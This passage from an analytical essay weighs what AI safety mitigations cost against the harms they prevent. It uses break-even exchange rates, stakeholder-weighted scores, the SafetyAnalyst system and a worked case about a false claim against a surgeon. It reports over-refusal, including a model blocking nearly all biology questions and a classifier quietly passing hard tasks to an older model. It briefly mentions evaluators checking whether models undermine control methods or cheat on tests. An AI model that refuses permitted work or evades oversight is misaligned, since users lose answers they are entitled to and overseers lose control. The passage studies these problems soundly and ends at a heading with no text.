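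A developer may not know exactly how bad a false answer is, but it can calculate how bad one would have to be to justify a mitigation. The filter that removes 8,000 correct answers and 500 wrong ones is justified only if avoiding one wrong answer is worth more than 8,000/500 = 16 correct answers. That value must include the benefit to both the complainant and the person who would have been misled.

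The break-even point changes with what users would otherwise have done and with what else the developer could have done.

| Situation | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter compared with doing nothing | 8,000 | 500 | 16 |
| 6,000 users easily find the correct answer elsewhere | 2,000 | 500 | 4 |
| In addition, half of the misled users would have noticed the error | 2,000 | 250 | 8 |
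| The filter compared with a correction that fixes 400 errors and removes nothing | 8,000 | 100 | 80 |

The last comparison matters most when a correction is available, because the filter's only added benefit is then preventing the 100 errors that the correction would have missed.

An exchange rate of 16 seems easy to justify for a false story that someone went to prison, if most of the lost answers are details such as where he worked. It seems much too high for a wrong date of birth. UtilityBench's scale allows a rough check. Replacing a correct answer with an unnecessary refusal loses 3 points, and replacing a wrong answer with a refusal saves *L* − 2 points, where *L* is the penalty for the wrong answer. With 16 correct answers lost for each wrong answer blocked, the losses equal the savings when *L* is 50, about ten times the benchmark's average. The scale reflects the consequences of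 relying on a wrong answer, so damage to the complainant's reputation would largely be additional.

The complainant's benefit is better counted as a single amount, because it may not grow steadily with the number of false answers. He can lose a job because one employer reads the story, after which another 400 strangers reading it may do him little further harm. Suppose that not being misled is worth as much to each of the 500 askers as three correct answers. That offsets 1,500 of the 8,000 lost answers, so stopping the story would have to be worth more than 6,500 correct answers to the complainant to outweigh the loss. This assumes that a benefit counts equally whoever receives it.

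### A precedent in drug approval

Drug regulators can also make two kinds of mistake, and wrongly rejecting a drug is much harder to see than wrongly approving one. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a useless drug with side effects, doctors can identify the patients it harms, but if the agency rejects a drug that works, the patients who would have recovered may never know the drug existed.

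Trials conventionally allow a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that does not work, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what the chance should be if regulators wanted to minimise the total expected harm from both mistakes. They used American health statistics to estimate the severity of each disease as

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease).

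The formula gave 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, 0.05 for prostate cancer and 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment. Wrongly rejecting a drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad for each patient as wrongly approving one, while for prostate cancer a wrong approval is somewhat worse. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that a new drug is as likely to work as not, then looked for the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm.

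The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best error rate at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The conventional 2.5 per cent is thus far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also found that the 2.5 per cent rate would suit a mild disease affecting 15,000 to 25,000 people.

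The exact percentages depend on rough assumptions, such as that every drug has the same side effects. But the approach would suit AI developers, who could set a separate error rate for each subject based on how much harm a dangerous answer and a lost answer would each do. Regulators have been slow to move away from the convention. In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance on trials that use Bayesian statistics, which combine new data with earlier evidence. According to a blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first design approach listed in the guidance is still to match a conventional rate of wrong approvals.

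### When the harm is rare and catastrophic

Montazerhodjat and Lo could rely on records of millions of patients, but a developer that blocks biology questions to prevent an attack with an engineered virus has no such data.

Suppose users lose 10 million correct answers a year to the block, and the developer considers an attack as bad as losing 100 billion. The block is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than 1 in 10,000. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit is ten times the loss. If it lowers the chance by 1 in a million, the benefit is a hundredth of the loss. The developer could not tell from a few years without an attack which figure is closer to the truth. Averaging the two gives about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of that comes from the higher guess. The figure of 100 billion is also a guess, and a developer could justify nearly any block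 by raising it.

Dominitz and Manski study a rule for choosing when probabilities are poorly known. It selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of what would have been the best choice. In this example, blocking has a maximum regret of 9.9 million answers, which occurs if the reduction is 1 in a million. Answering has a maximum regret of 90 million, which occurs if the reduction is 1 in 1,000, so the rule selects blocking. But if the developer considers 1 in 10,000 the largest plausible reduction, answering has no regret and the rule selects it instead. To use the rule, the developer must guess the upper limit of the probability instead of the probability itself.

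Defenders of broad safeguards can reply that the decision doesn't require a precise probability. If a block proves too broad, the developer can loosen it, and most users will have lost a few months of better answers, whereas nobody can undo a pandemic. Treating an unknown probability as zero until someone measures it would mean waiting for the first attack. This was essentially Anthropic's position when it blocked almost all biology questions at the launch of Claude Fable 5.

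This reply is convincing for a temporary block with a good fallback, where users lose little and the developer is working on something narrower. It weakens the longer the block lasts. Some losses are irreversible, since a patient may die before a delayed treatment arrives, and answers to a few biology questions could lead to discoveries that help prevent a pandemic. The chance of losing such a discovery is as uncertain as the chance of an attack.

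The reply also depends on the block making an attack less likely. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, the block may reduce the risk of an attack by close to zero, however terrible the attack would be. A developer could publish the smallest reduction in risk that would justify its block, and its reasons for believing the block achieves it. Biologists and security experts could then dispute a specific number.

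## Weighting the people affected

The calculations so far have treated a benefit as equally important whoever receives it. A stakeholder-weighted metric drops that assumption. An evaluator lists the groups that a mitigation affects, estimates what each group gains or loses, multiplies each figure by a stated weight and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*G*₁ + *w*₂*G*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*G*ₙ.

Here *G* is a group's total gain, which is negative if the group loses, and *w* is its weight. A positive score favours the mitigation.

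The gains need a common unit, such as correct answers. The earlier filter removed 8,000 correct answers and 500 wrong ones, and avoiding a wrong answer again counts as three correct ones. Suppose ending the false story is worth 5,000 correct answers to the complainant, and 20 people with the same name lose ten answers each.

| Group | People | Total gain or loss | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
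| Complainant | 1 | +5,000 | +5,000 |
| People asking about him | 10,000 | −6,500 | −0.65 |
| People with the same name | 20 | −200 | −10 |

If every weight is 1, the score is −1,700 and the filter fails. It passes if the complainant's weight is above 1.34.

Leaving out the weights still means choosing how much each group counts. A plain total counts every lost answer equally, so the 10,000 people asking dominate the result. Adding the averages instead gives about +4,989, most of which comes from the complainant.

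A weight should express only how much priority a group deserves, because the estimate already includes how much its members stand to lose. An answer about a drug's side effects may be worth more to a patient than to a curious reader, but an evaluator who gave patients a higher weight for that reason would count the difference twice.

An evaluator who leaves a group off the list of people affected gives it a weight of zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a review of 2,182 AI safety papers, found that their abstracts describe what a model does, such as producing a harmful output, rather than who suffers from it. About 37 per cent of the abstracts described no harm, and none named Black communities. An evaluator who took the list from this literature would probably miss some groups.

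### SafetyAnalyst

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is an early working system that adds up effects on stakeholders. It compares the harms and benefits of a helpful answer to determine whether a chatbot should answer a prompt.

A language model first lists the stakeholders the answer could affect. For a question about the causes of the Rwandan genocide, these included the user, survivors and historians. For each stakeholder, the model lists actions that could follow from the answer and the harmful or beneficial effects of each action. It labels each effect's likelihood as low (under 30 per cent), medium or high (over 70 per cent), its extent as one of four levels from minor to major, and its timing as immediate or later. One possible benefit is access to accurate information, so the system can record what the user would lose from a refusal.

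The harmfulness score is

*H* = Σ *γ* × *W*(action) × *W*(likelihood) × *W*(extent) × *W*(immediacy),

added over every effect of every action on every stakeholder. Harmful actions fall into 16 categories, such as defamation and privacy, each with its own weight. Beneficial actions have a weight of −1, and *γ* discounts benefits and later effects. The system flags a prompt as unsafe if *H* is above zero. "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" scored −0.05, so it narrowly passed. Li and colleagues point out that a higher weight on deception could reverse that result.

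SafetyAnalyst weights kinds of harm but not the people affected. None of its 28 adjustable weights applies to a stakeholder, and its formula doesn't include the number of people in each group. "Users" count once whether there are ten or ten million, and a group counts twice if the model lists it under two names.

To build it, Li and colleagues had five large models produce 18.5 million stakeholders, actions, effects and labels for 18,901 prompts. They trained two small models on this data, one for harms and one for benefits. They then chose the weights for harms and benefits that best reproduced the labels of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset.

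On 300 other WildJailbreak prompts, the system had an F1 score of 88.8 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the system flags. Across a set of public benchmarks, the system averaged 81.2, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, the next-best specialised system, and 81.6 for GPT-4.

That average is weak evidence that the system lets harmless requests through. About 90 per cent of the prompts came from benchmarks with only harmful prompts, which don't measure how often the system wrongly blocks harmless ones. On the one benchmark that also had harmless prompts, SafetyAnalyst scored 90.9 on plain prompts and 79.6 on prompts disguised to get past safeguards, below WildGuard's 91.7 and 85.5.

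### What fitted weights can justify

Defamation received the highest weight of the 16 categories, ahead of child harm and self-harm. The weights were fitted to separate the prompts labelled harmful from the rest, so a category can get a high weight simply because it seldom comes up in harmless prompts. The ranking is therefore not evidence that people consider defamation worse than harm to a child.

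The weight on benefits has a similar problem. A beneficial effect counted for 7.59 per cent as much as a harmful one, so at face value it takes about 13 benefits to offset one harm. When Li and colleagues scrambled the information about benefits, F1 on WildJailbreak fell only from 88.8 to 88.5, whereas scrambling the information about harms lowered it to 76.6. They suspect that the labels underrate benefits. If so, the fitted weights underrate them too, and a developer who used those weights to show that lost answers hardly matter would be reasoning in a circle.

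The system can classify well and still misidentify who gains and who loses. When people checked the effects it listed, they judged only 54.4 per cent of the harmful ones and 56.1 per cent of the beneficial ones plausible, excluding cases where they were unsure.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested whether SafetyAnalyst's weights could represent people's views. In the study, 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them borderline. The researchers refitted the weights to the ratings of 100 prompts and predicted the ratings of the other 50. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

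| Method | Fitted to average ratings | Fitted to each person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.386 | not applicable |
| SafetyAnalyst | 0.361 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1, given examples of ratings | 0.254 | 0.196 |

Using one set of weights for everybody was barely better than guessing. Personal weights helped, which suggests that people weigh harms differently. But GPT-4.1 did better with average ratings than SafetyAnalyst did with personal ones, so disagreement between people cannot fully explain why the shared weights did so poorly. The lists of effects or the formula probably leave out something that matters to people.

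The ratings also give little support for weighting defamation most heavily. Prompts involving direct physical danger tended to get higher ratings, while those involving social harm, which includes damage to reputation, tended to get lower ones. The two results do not strictly conflict, because defamation is an action and social harm is an effect, but they are still a good reason not to apply weights fitted to one dataset elsewhere.

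Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, weight people instead of kinds of harm. They rank nine groups by how serious it is to harm them, and a type of harm scores higher if it mostly affects groups near the top. In their illustrative ranking, the general public comes first and users fourth. "Subjects", who presumably include a person falsely accused by a chatbot, come second to last.

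Vei and colleagues prefer ranks because precise numbers are often arbitrary. But their formula spaces the groups evenly, which in effect gives them weights of 1/18, 3/18, 5/18 and so on up to 17/18. Harm to a user then counts 3.7 times as much as harm to a subject. Reputational harm scored 0.67 with the illustrative ranking, but could score anything from 0.23 to 0.76 with other rankings. Swapping a few neighbouring groups hardly changed which harms came out worst, but people who disagree about whether the complainant or the public matters more would make much larger changes to the ranking.

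### Where weights can come from

Experts can estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable.

Saeri and colleagues compared very different harms on a single severity scale, which implies exchange rates between human casualties and money. Its highest level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which implies $100,000 per death. A lower level covers 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, which implies about $1 million per casualty. Saeri and colleagues warn that the examples at each level might not be equivalent. AI expertise also gives no one special authority to decide how many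 lost answers equal a ruined reputation.

Surveys can include the people whom experts overlook, but the answers depend on what the researchers ask. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked 295 Americans to imagine a use of AI and rate the harms and benefits of developing it and of not developing it. Participants' final verdicts were more closely related to their ratings for not developing it than to their ratings for developing it. A survey about a mitigation should therefore describe what users would lose as well as the harm it prevents.

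Many people find it easier to choose between two concerns than to put a number on each. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), students compared six concerns about AI, including privacy and accuracy, in all 15 possible pairs. The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each concern a strength *s* such that

P(A chosen over B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

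If accuracy has a strength of 2 and privacy a strength of 1, people choose accuracy two-thirds of the time, but this doesn't mean accuracy is twice as important. If everyone thought accuracy was only slightly more important, they would choose it every time, and its strength relative to privacy would have no upper limit. Pairwise choices can give an exchange rate only if the options include amounts, such as one false accusation against 50 lost answers.

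Affected people can also set the rules together. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff jointly designed an algorithm for distributing donations. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that the project combined participants' rankings with the Borda rule, which gives points by position. With three possible fixes, each participant's first choice would get two points, their second choice one point and their last choice none. The rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so a complainant facing ruin and a user with a mild preference would each give two points to their first choice.

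Panels can also choose weights directly. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a public budget, citizens set the weights before the calculation runs. Doing the same for a mitigation would make it harder for a developer to pick weights that give the result it wants. But someone must still decide how much each panel member's vote counts. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) suggests that doctors should have more say than ethicists about software that looks for cancer in scans, and acknowledges that such weights are subjective. Third parties are also hard to recruit because few know they have lost an answer. A developer could invite people who ask similar questions about someone else.

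Different weights can lead to very different decisions, whatever their source. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, scored combinations of policies against harms from AI in the media. They added the expected reduction in harm to public support and subtracted the cost, each with its own weight. The best combinations typically contained one policy when the weights were equal, but 11 on average when only the reduction in harm counted.

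### The public's view of who should come first

In welfare economics, a distributional weight counts a gain for more when it goes to someone worse off. Layard and Oparina (2026) estimated such weights in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, using a survey of 2,068 UK adults by the polling company YouGov in August 2025. Respondents rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then judged how important it is to raise someone else's by one point from various starting levels. Layard and Oparina fixed the importance of going from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents rated the other steps from 0 to 100.

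| Step in life satisfaction | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

These weights can reverse a decision. Raising 1,000 people from 2 to 3 counts for 1,000 × 100 = 100,000, while raising 1,500 people from 8 to 9 counts for only 1,500 × 50 = 75,000, even though it helps more people.

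Layard and Oparina summarise the answers with the social welfare function

*S* = Σ *U*^(1 − *α*) / (1 − *α*),

where *U* is each person's life satisfaction and *α* measures aversion to inequality. An extra point for someone at level *U* has a weight proportional to *U*^(−*α*). If *α* is 0, everyone's gains count equally, as Jeremy Bentham proposed. As *α* grows without limit, only the least satisfied person matters, a position that Layard and Oparina associate with John Rawls. Their estimate is 0.48. It gives someone at level 9 a weight of (9/2)^(−0.48), or 49 per cent of the weight of someone at level 2, which matches the survey.

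The estimate is less certain than its small statistical error suggests. Twenty-one per cent of respondents said the questions made no sense at all. Among them *α* was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense. Another study, which asked 300 UK adults to choose between gambles, found much stronger aversion to inequality. In that study, raising someone from 8 to 10 was worth between 2 and 13 per cent as much as raising someone from 2 to 4, compared with more than half as much in Layard and Oparina's survey.

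A developer could borrow the survey's method by fixing the harm of one false accusation at 100 and asking people to rate various lost answers against it. The published weights are much less useful, because they apply to life satisfaction and nobody knows how much a lost answer reduces it.

Suppose a false story lowers a man's life satisfaction from 7 to 3. Undoing that is worth 83 + 80 + 72 + 69 = 304. If each reader who loses an answer is also at 7 and drops by 0.001 points, the loss per reader is 0.069, so it would take about 4,400 readers to outweigh his loss. Without the weights, it would take 4,000. With the weights but a drop of only 0.0001 points per reader, it would take about 44,000, so the guess about the size of the drop matters far more than the weights.

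The function also treats people as interchangeable. A man whom a chatbot has falsely called a criminal gets no more priority than someone equally unhappy for another reason. Many people would say the man has a stronger claim because he was wronged.

### Can small losses add up to a serious wrong?

Giving the complainant a high weight does not fully answer that concern. If a false story harms him as much as losing 5,000 answers would and his weight is 100, the filter still does more weighted harm than good once more than 500,000 people each lose an answer.

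The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example of why this seems wrong. A worker is trapped under electrical equipment at a television station during a World Cup match, and rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Most people think the station should rescue him at once, no matter how many viewers are watching. Each viewer would lose very little, and nobody would experience the combined loss.

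Li, Pyatkin and colleagues accept that "simply summing harmful and beneficial effects" will not be enough for safe decisions, partly because it may be impossible to measure some values on a common scale.

A stricter version of the objection is that a person's right to accuracy should never be traded off against other people's interests. That would rule out leaving a false accusation in place because many users like the chatbot as it is. It would not by itself justify a broad block, since an effective correction would protect the right just as well.

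The objection is convincing when every other loss is trivial, but some lost answers, such as a warning about a medicine, are important. A good rule has to protect the complainant without ignoring the people who needed those answers.

Two invented cases help to test the three common replies. In both, a chatbot falsely reports a criminal conviction. A correction would remove four-fifths of the false reports and no correct answers, while blocking the name would remove all of both.

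| | Private individual | Mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a year | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct answers before any fix | 80 | 8,000 |
| False reports before any fix | 5 | 500 |
| False reports after a correction | 1 | 100 |
| Correct answers lost to a block | 80 | 8,000 |

If the false story harms the mayor and the private individual each as much as 5,000 lost answers harm users, then blocking the private individual's name does less harm than doing nothing, even in an unweighted total. The objection matters mainly for the mayor, because many more people ask about him.

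When adding up users' losses, an evaluator can leave out any that are tiny compared with the complainant's harm. This works well for the private individual, because it excludes the loss to people who are idly curious about him but still counts the loss to someone deciding whether to lend him money.

Ignoring small individual losses works less well when voters cannot find out how their mayor handled the town's budget. Each voter loses little, because one vote rarely decides an election, so the evaluator would ignore every voter's loss. Yet a badly informed electorate might re-elect a bad mayor. Counting the town's interest in an informed vote as one large claim would avoid this problem.

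Any cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, and small losses can accumulate. If a developer blocked 1,000 names and judged each block separately, it might never count the trivial answers that the same users lost each time.

The developer can set a minimum protection by ruling out every option that leaves the complainant with too many false reports. It can then choose the best-scoring option that remains. Barnett and colleagues recommend ruling out unworkable policies in the same way. Lay people tended to support government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news, with an average agreement of 5.8 out of 7. The researchers excluded this proposal regardless of public support because they thought it would violate press freedom.

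If the developer's limit is one false report per 100 questions, the correction passes in both cases. If the limit is one per 1,000, the correction fails and only the block is left. Users then lose 80 answers about the private individual, which may be acceptable, but 8,000 about the mayor.

A stricter limit for the mayor is easier to defend if the developer can find a narrower fix, such as a filter that stops only statements about his criminal record. The public could also have a minimum protection, such as a requirement that the chatbot still answer questions about an official's public acts, which the full block would not meet. If no option met both minimums, the developer would have to relax one of them and explain why. The mayor's protection should cover only false statements, or a mayor could use it to hide a real scandal.

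The developer can report each group's gains and losses separately instead of combining them into a total. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) supports this with evidence that demographic groups rate the same harms differently, so a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to them. Yoon and colleagues' results also differ by language, which a total would hide.

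In the mayor's case, separate figures would let readers compare the block with the correction and apply their own weights. The private individual's figures would rest on 100 questions, and publishing them under his name would spread the accusation further. The developer could combine his case with those of other private complainants, but it would still have to decide which fix to use for him.

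## Whether a stakeholder-weighted score can be computed today

Suppose a surgeon complains that a chatbot falsely tells people she has lost her medical licence. In a year, people ask it 2,000 questions about her. It answers 1,500 correctly, repeats the false claim in 200 replies and leaves 300 unanswered. Another 1,000 questions concern people who share her name, including a doctor who did lose a licence. The chatbot answers 800 of these correctly and 20 wrongly. It also receives a million unrelated questions and gets 800,000 right and 50,000 wrong. A few hundred of these unrelated questions happen to mention the name, for example in a hospital's telephone list.

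### Five responses to one complaint

The developer could do nothing, correct the claim, block any statement that a person with this name lost a licence, block the name, or withdraw the chatbot. Each cell below gives the wrong answers avoided, then the correct answers lost.

| Response | Questions about the surgeon | Questions about namesakes | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
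| Correct the claim | 160 / 160 gained | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Block the claim | 190 / 60 | 10 / 150 | 0 / 0 |
| Block the name | 200 / 1,500 | 20 / 800 | 10 / 300 |
| Withdraw the chatbot | 200 / 1,500 | 20 / 800 | 50,000 / 800,000 |

The correction turns 160 false answers into true ones but misses 40. Blocking the claim misses only 10, but it also blocks true answers about the doctor who did lose a licence, which that doctor's patients would want.

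As before, avoiding a wrong answer counts as much as three correct answers. The benefit to the surgeon is worth 5,000 correct answers if the false claim disappears, 4,500 if 10 false answers remain and 4,000 if 40 remain. With equal weights, blocking the claim scores 4,500 + (3 × 190 − 60) + (3 × 10 − 150) = 4,890. The other two sets of weights multiply either the surgeon's benefit or everyone else's gains and losses by ten.

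| Response | Equal weights | Surgeon × 10 | Third parties × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the claim | 4,640 | 40,640 | 10,400 |
| Block the claim | **4,890** | 45,390 | 8,400 |
| Block the name | 3,090 | **48,090** | −14,100 |
| Withdraw the chatbot | −646,640 | −601,640 | −6,511,400 |

The highest-scoring option is different under each of the three sets of weights. Under all three, correcting the claim and blocking the claim both score higher than doing nothing, and withdrawal scores lowest. Correcting the claim would score higher than doing nothing under any positive weights, because no group loses from it. Withdrawal would likewise always score lower than blocking the name, because it protects the surgeon no better and harms unrelated users far more.

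The other rankings depend on the surgeon's weight relative to that of third parties. The correction ranks first if her weight is less than half theirs, blocking the name ranks first if it is more than 4.6 times theirs, and blocking the claim ranks first in between. Blocking the name ranks below doing nothing if third parties' weight is more than about 2.6 times hers.

A small change in one guess can matter as much as the weights. If the correction were worth 4,300 correct answers to the surgeon instead of 4,000, it would win under equal weights, by 4,940 to 4,890. Nobody could estimate the damage from 40 remaining false answers precisely enough to choose between 4,000 and 4,300.

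### What each input requires

The arithmetic is easy, but the developer holds the data for only two of the five inputs.

| Input | Who has the data | Cost | Main uncertainty | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of relevant questions | The developer | Low | Which person each question is about | Staff would have to search private chats |
| Accuracy before and after | The developer, which has both versions | Moderate | Small samples and unrealistic questions | The answer key is a file on a named person |
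| Available substitutes | Nobody | High | Whether people who agree to be followed are typical | Researchers need consent to record what users read next |
| Value per answer | Nobody | High | Possibly a factor of ten or more | Reasons for asking may involve health or money |
| Weights | Nobody, since people have to choose them | Moderate | Disagreement that more data cannot settle | Few, if a panel sees only totals |

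Developers can search their records on a very large scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet, and says Anthropic's account of it shows "how expensive knowing is". Searching for a name is much simpler, but the developer would still have to separate the surgeon from other people with her name, and it cannot count chats it never stored. Last year's count may also be a poor forecast, because news of the complaint could lead many more people to ask about her.

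To measure accuracy, an evaluator could ask the chatbot 200 questions, five times each with the fix and five times each without it, which produces 2,000 answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so answers of 500 tokens (a few hundred words) would cost about $40 in total. If a person needs three minutes to check each answer and earns $40 an hour, the checking would cost $4,000. That is affordable for a disputed case but expensive for a developer with thousands of complaints. The result would still be imprecise, with a margin of error between 5 and 6 percentage points for 200 questions and an accuracy of 80 per cent.

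Substitutes are harder to measure because users look for them after leaving the chatbot. A researcher could recruit people who agree to have their searches recorded, but few of them would ask about this surgeon. Yet substitutes could change the decision. If half of the lost correct answers were easy to find elsewhere, blocking the name would become better than blocking the claim once the surgeon counted 2.2 times as much as third parties, instead of 4.6 times.

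The value of an answer affects some comparisons more than others. If avoiding a wrong answer were worth ten correct ones instead of three, the correction would no longer beat blocking the claim at any of these weights, but the point at which blocking the name wins would fall only from 4.6 to about 4.2. A developer could therefore pay to measure the inputs that might change its decision and use rough guesses for the others.

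A panel could choose the weights, which would cost less than tracking users across the internet. But a second panel might choose different weights, and nobody could determine by measurement which panel was right.

### People whose names are rarely searched

Most people are much less famous than a mayor or a well-known surgeon. If users ask about a man ten times a year and none of the replies contains a false claim, the true rate of false replies could still be as high as 26 per cent. An evaluator can get a more precise estimate by asking about him 1,000 times. If none of those replies contained a false claim, the rate for those questions would very probably be below 0.3 per cent. But the evaluator would still have to guess what real users ask, and the rate may differ between a landlord asking whether the man has a criminal record and a friend asking where he works.

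For such a person, the developer often doesn't need a precise count. If he has an unusual name, blocking it withholds so few answers that even a modest benefit to him would probably justify it. But if he has a common name, users may ask 5,000 questions a year about his namesakes. Those users bear nearly all the loss, and the developer has plenty of data about it even if it has little about him.

Developers could also combine similar cases. Two hundred private complainants with ten questions each would provide 2,000 questions, enough to compare different kinds of fix. The average could hide a few cases where the fix failed, so someone would still have to check each complainant's false claim separately. Published figures should cover the whole group, because a count of three questions about a named man could reveal who asked them.

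### What developers publish about false refusals

Anthropic publishes rates for both harmful and harmless requests. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 covers tests in seven languages on 16 areas of the company's usage policy. The harmless prompts deal with sensitive subjects but deserve an answer.

| Claude Fable 5 | API, without general instructions | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that got a harmless reply | 96.94% | 98.51% |
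| Harmless prompts refused | 0.01% | 0.49% |

The app's general instructions probably explain most of the difference between the columns. If so, they prevented harmful replies to about 1.6 per cent of the harmful prompts and caused refusals of about 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Readers can see both effects here, but they can't for most mitigations.

Anthropic ran these tests with Fable 5's classifiers on, but outside testers found that Fable 5 refused nearly every biology question they asked. Presumably, either few of Anthropic's harmless prompts involved biology, or the company counted a reply from the fallback model as an answer.

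Anthropic can also count a loss of information as an improvement. Before the launch, it instructed Fable 5 on Claude.ai not to give specific doses, timings or combinations of illegal drugs, even to users who said they wanted to reduce their own risk. The model could still give information that might save a life in the moment. Anthropic reports that the change significantly improved the model's behaviour on its tests. The change may well prevent harm, but some people will take the drugs anyway, and the reported result does not include what they lose by not knowing a safer dose.

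Anthropic acknowledges in the summary of its Fable 5.1 system card that the cybersecurity safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, but the summary gives no figure. Anthropic's figures, like the refusal rates published for the Apertus models, describe prompts, sessions or changes in a rate. The score needs the number of people who lost a correct answer, which none of these figures give.

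### What outside evaluators can examine

Outsiders can detect some losses with ordinary access. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, reports that many users thought Fable 5 had become less capable when it returned in July. An outside testing company found within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The testers could compare results from before and after the change, but an outsider who starts only after a complaint usually has no earlier answers.

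Since October 2026, some evaluators have had much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

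The stated purpose of this access is to assess the risks of building Anthropic's models. The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A report on lost answers might face fewer redactions, because a count of harmless medical questions would do little to help a competitor build a better model. Details of how to get past a classifier would be more likely to be redacted.

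OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the assessors' initial focus, "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". That focus excludes losses to members of the public who use ChatGPT.

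The assessors' individual tasks fit that description:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to control them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, and the systems that monitor models |
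| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |

The access matches these tasks too. Mowshowitz quotes a list that includes versions of models saved during training, source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, but not ChatGPT users' conversations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December, and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

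In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised these limits, objecting that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. These restrictions matter a great deal for finding hidden misbehaviour in a model, but much less for counting lost answers, which depends on user requests and access to both versions of the product.

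Independent advice on what assessors should examine has similar priorities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends covering at least how companies monitor their internal AI agents, how they restrict those agents, and whether their models are aligned. These are sensible priorities for a small number of experts, because nobody outside the companies can check these things. With those priorities, the same experts are unlikely to start counting refused questions about surgeons soon.

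A separate auditor could do that with far less access. The developer could provide two connections to the same model, one with the mitigation and one without, and let the auditor send a fixed set of questions to both. The auditor would not need source code, internal messages or anyone's chats. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests important alongside access, and a fixed question set would make this test repeatable. The developer would still have to supply the number of real questions, and the auditor could check that count on a sample with users' names removed. For a classifier that blocks dangerous biology, the unprotected connection would be a risk, so only vetted auditors could use it.

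Some terms in the current agreements would suit this work. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a name filter in ChatGPT affects a public product. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. An auditor with the same right could tell readers if a developer had refused to provide the unfiltered version.

### How people could game the score

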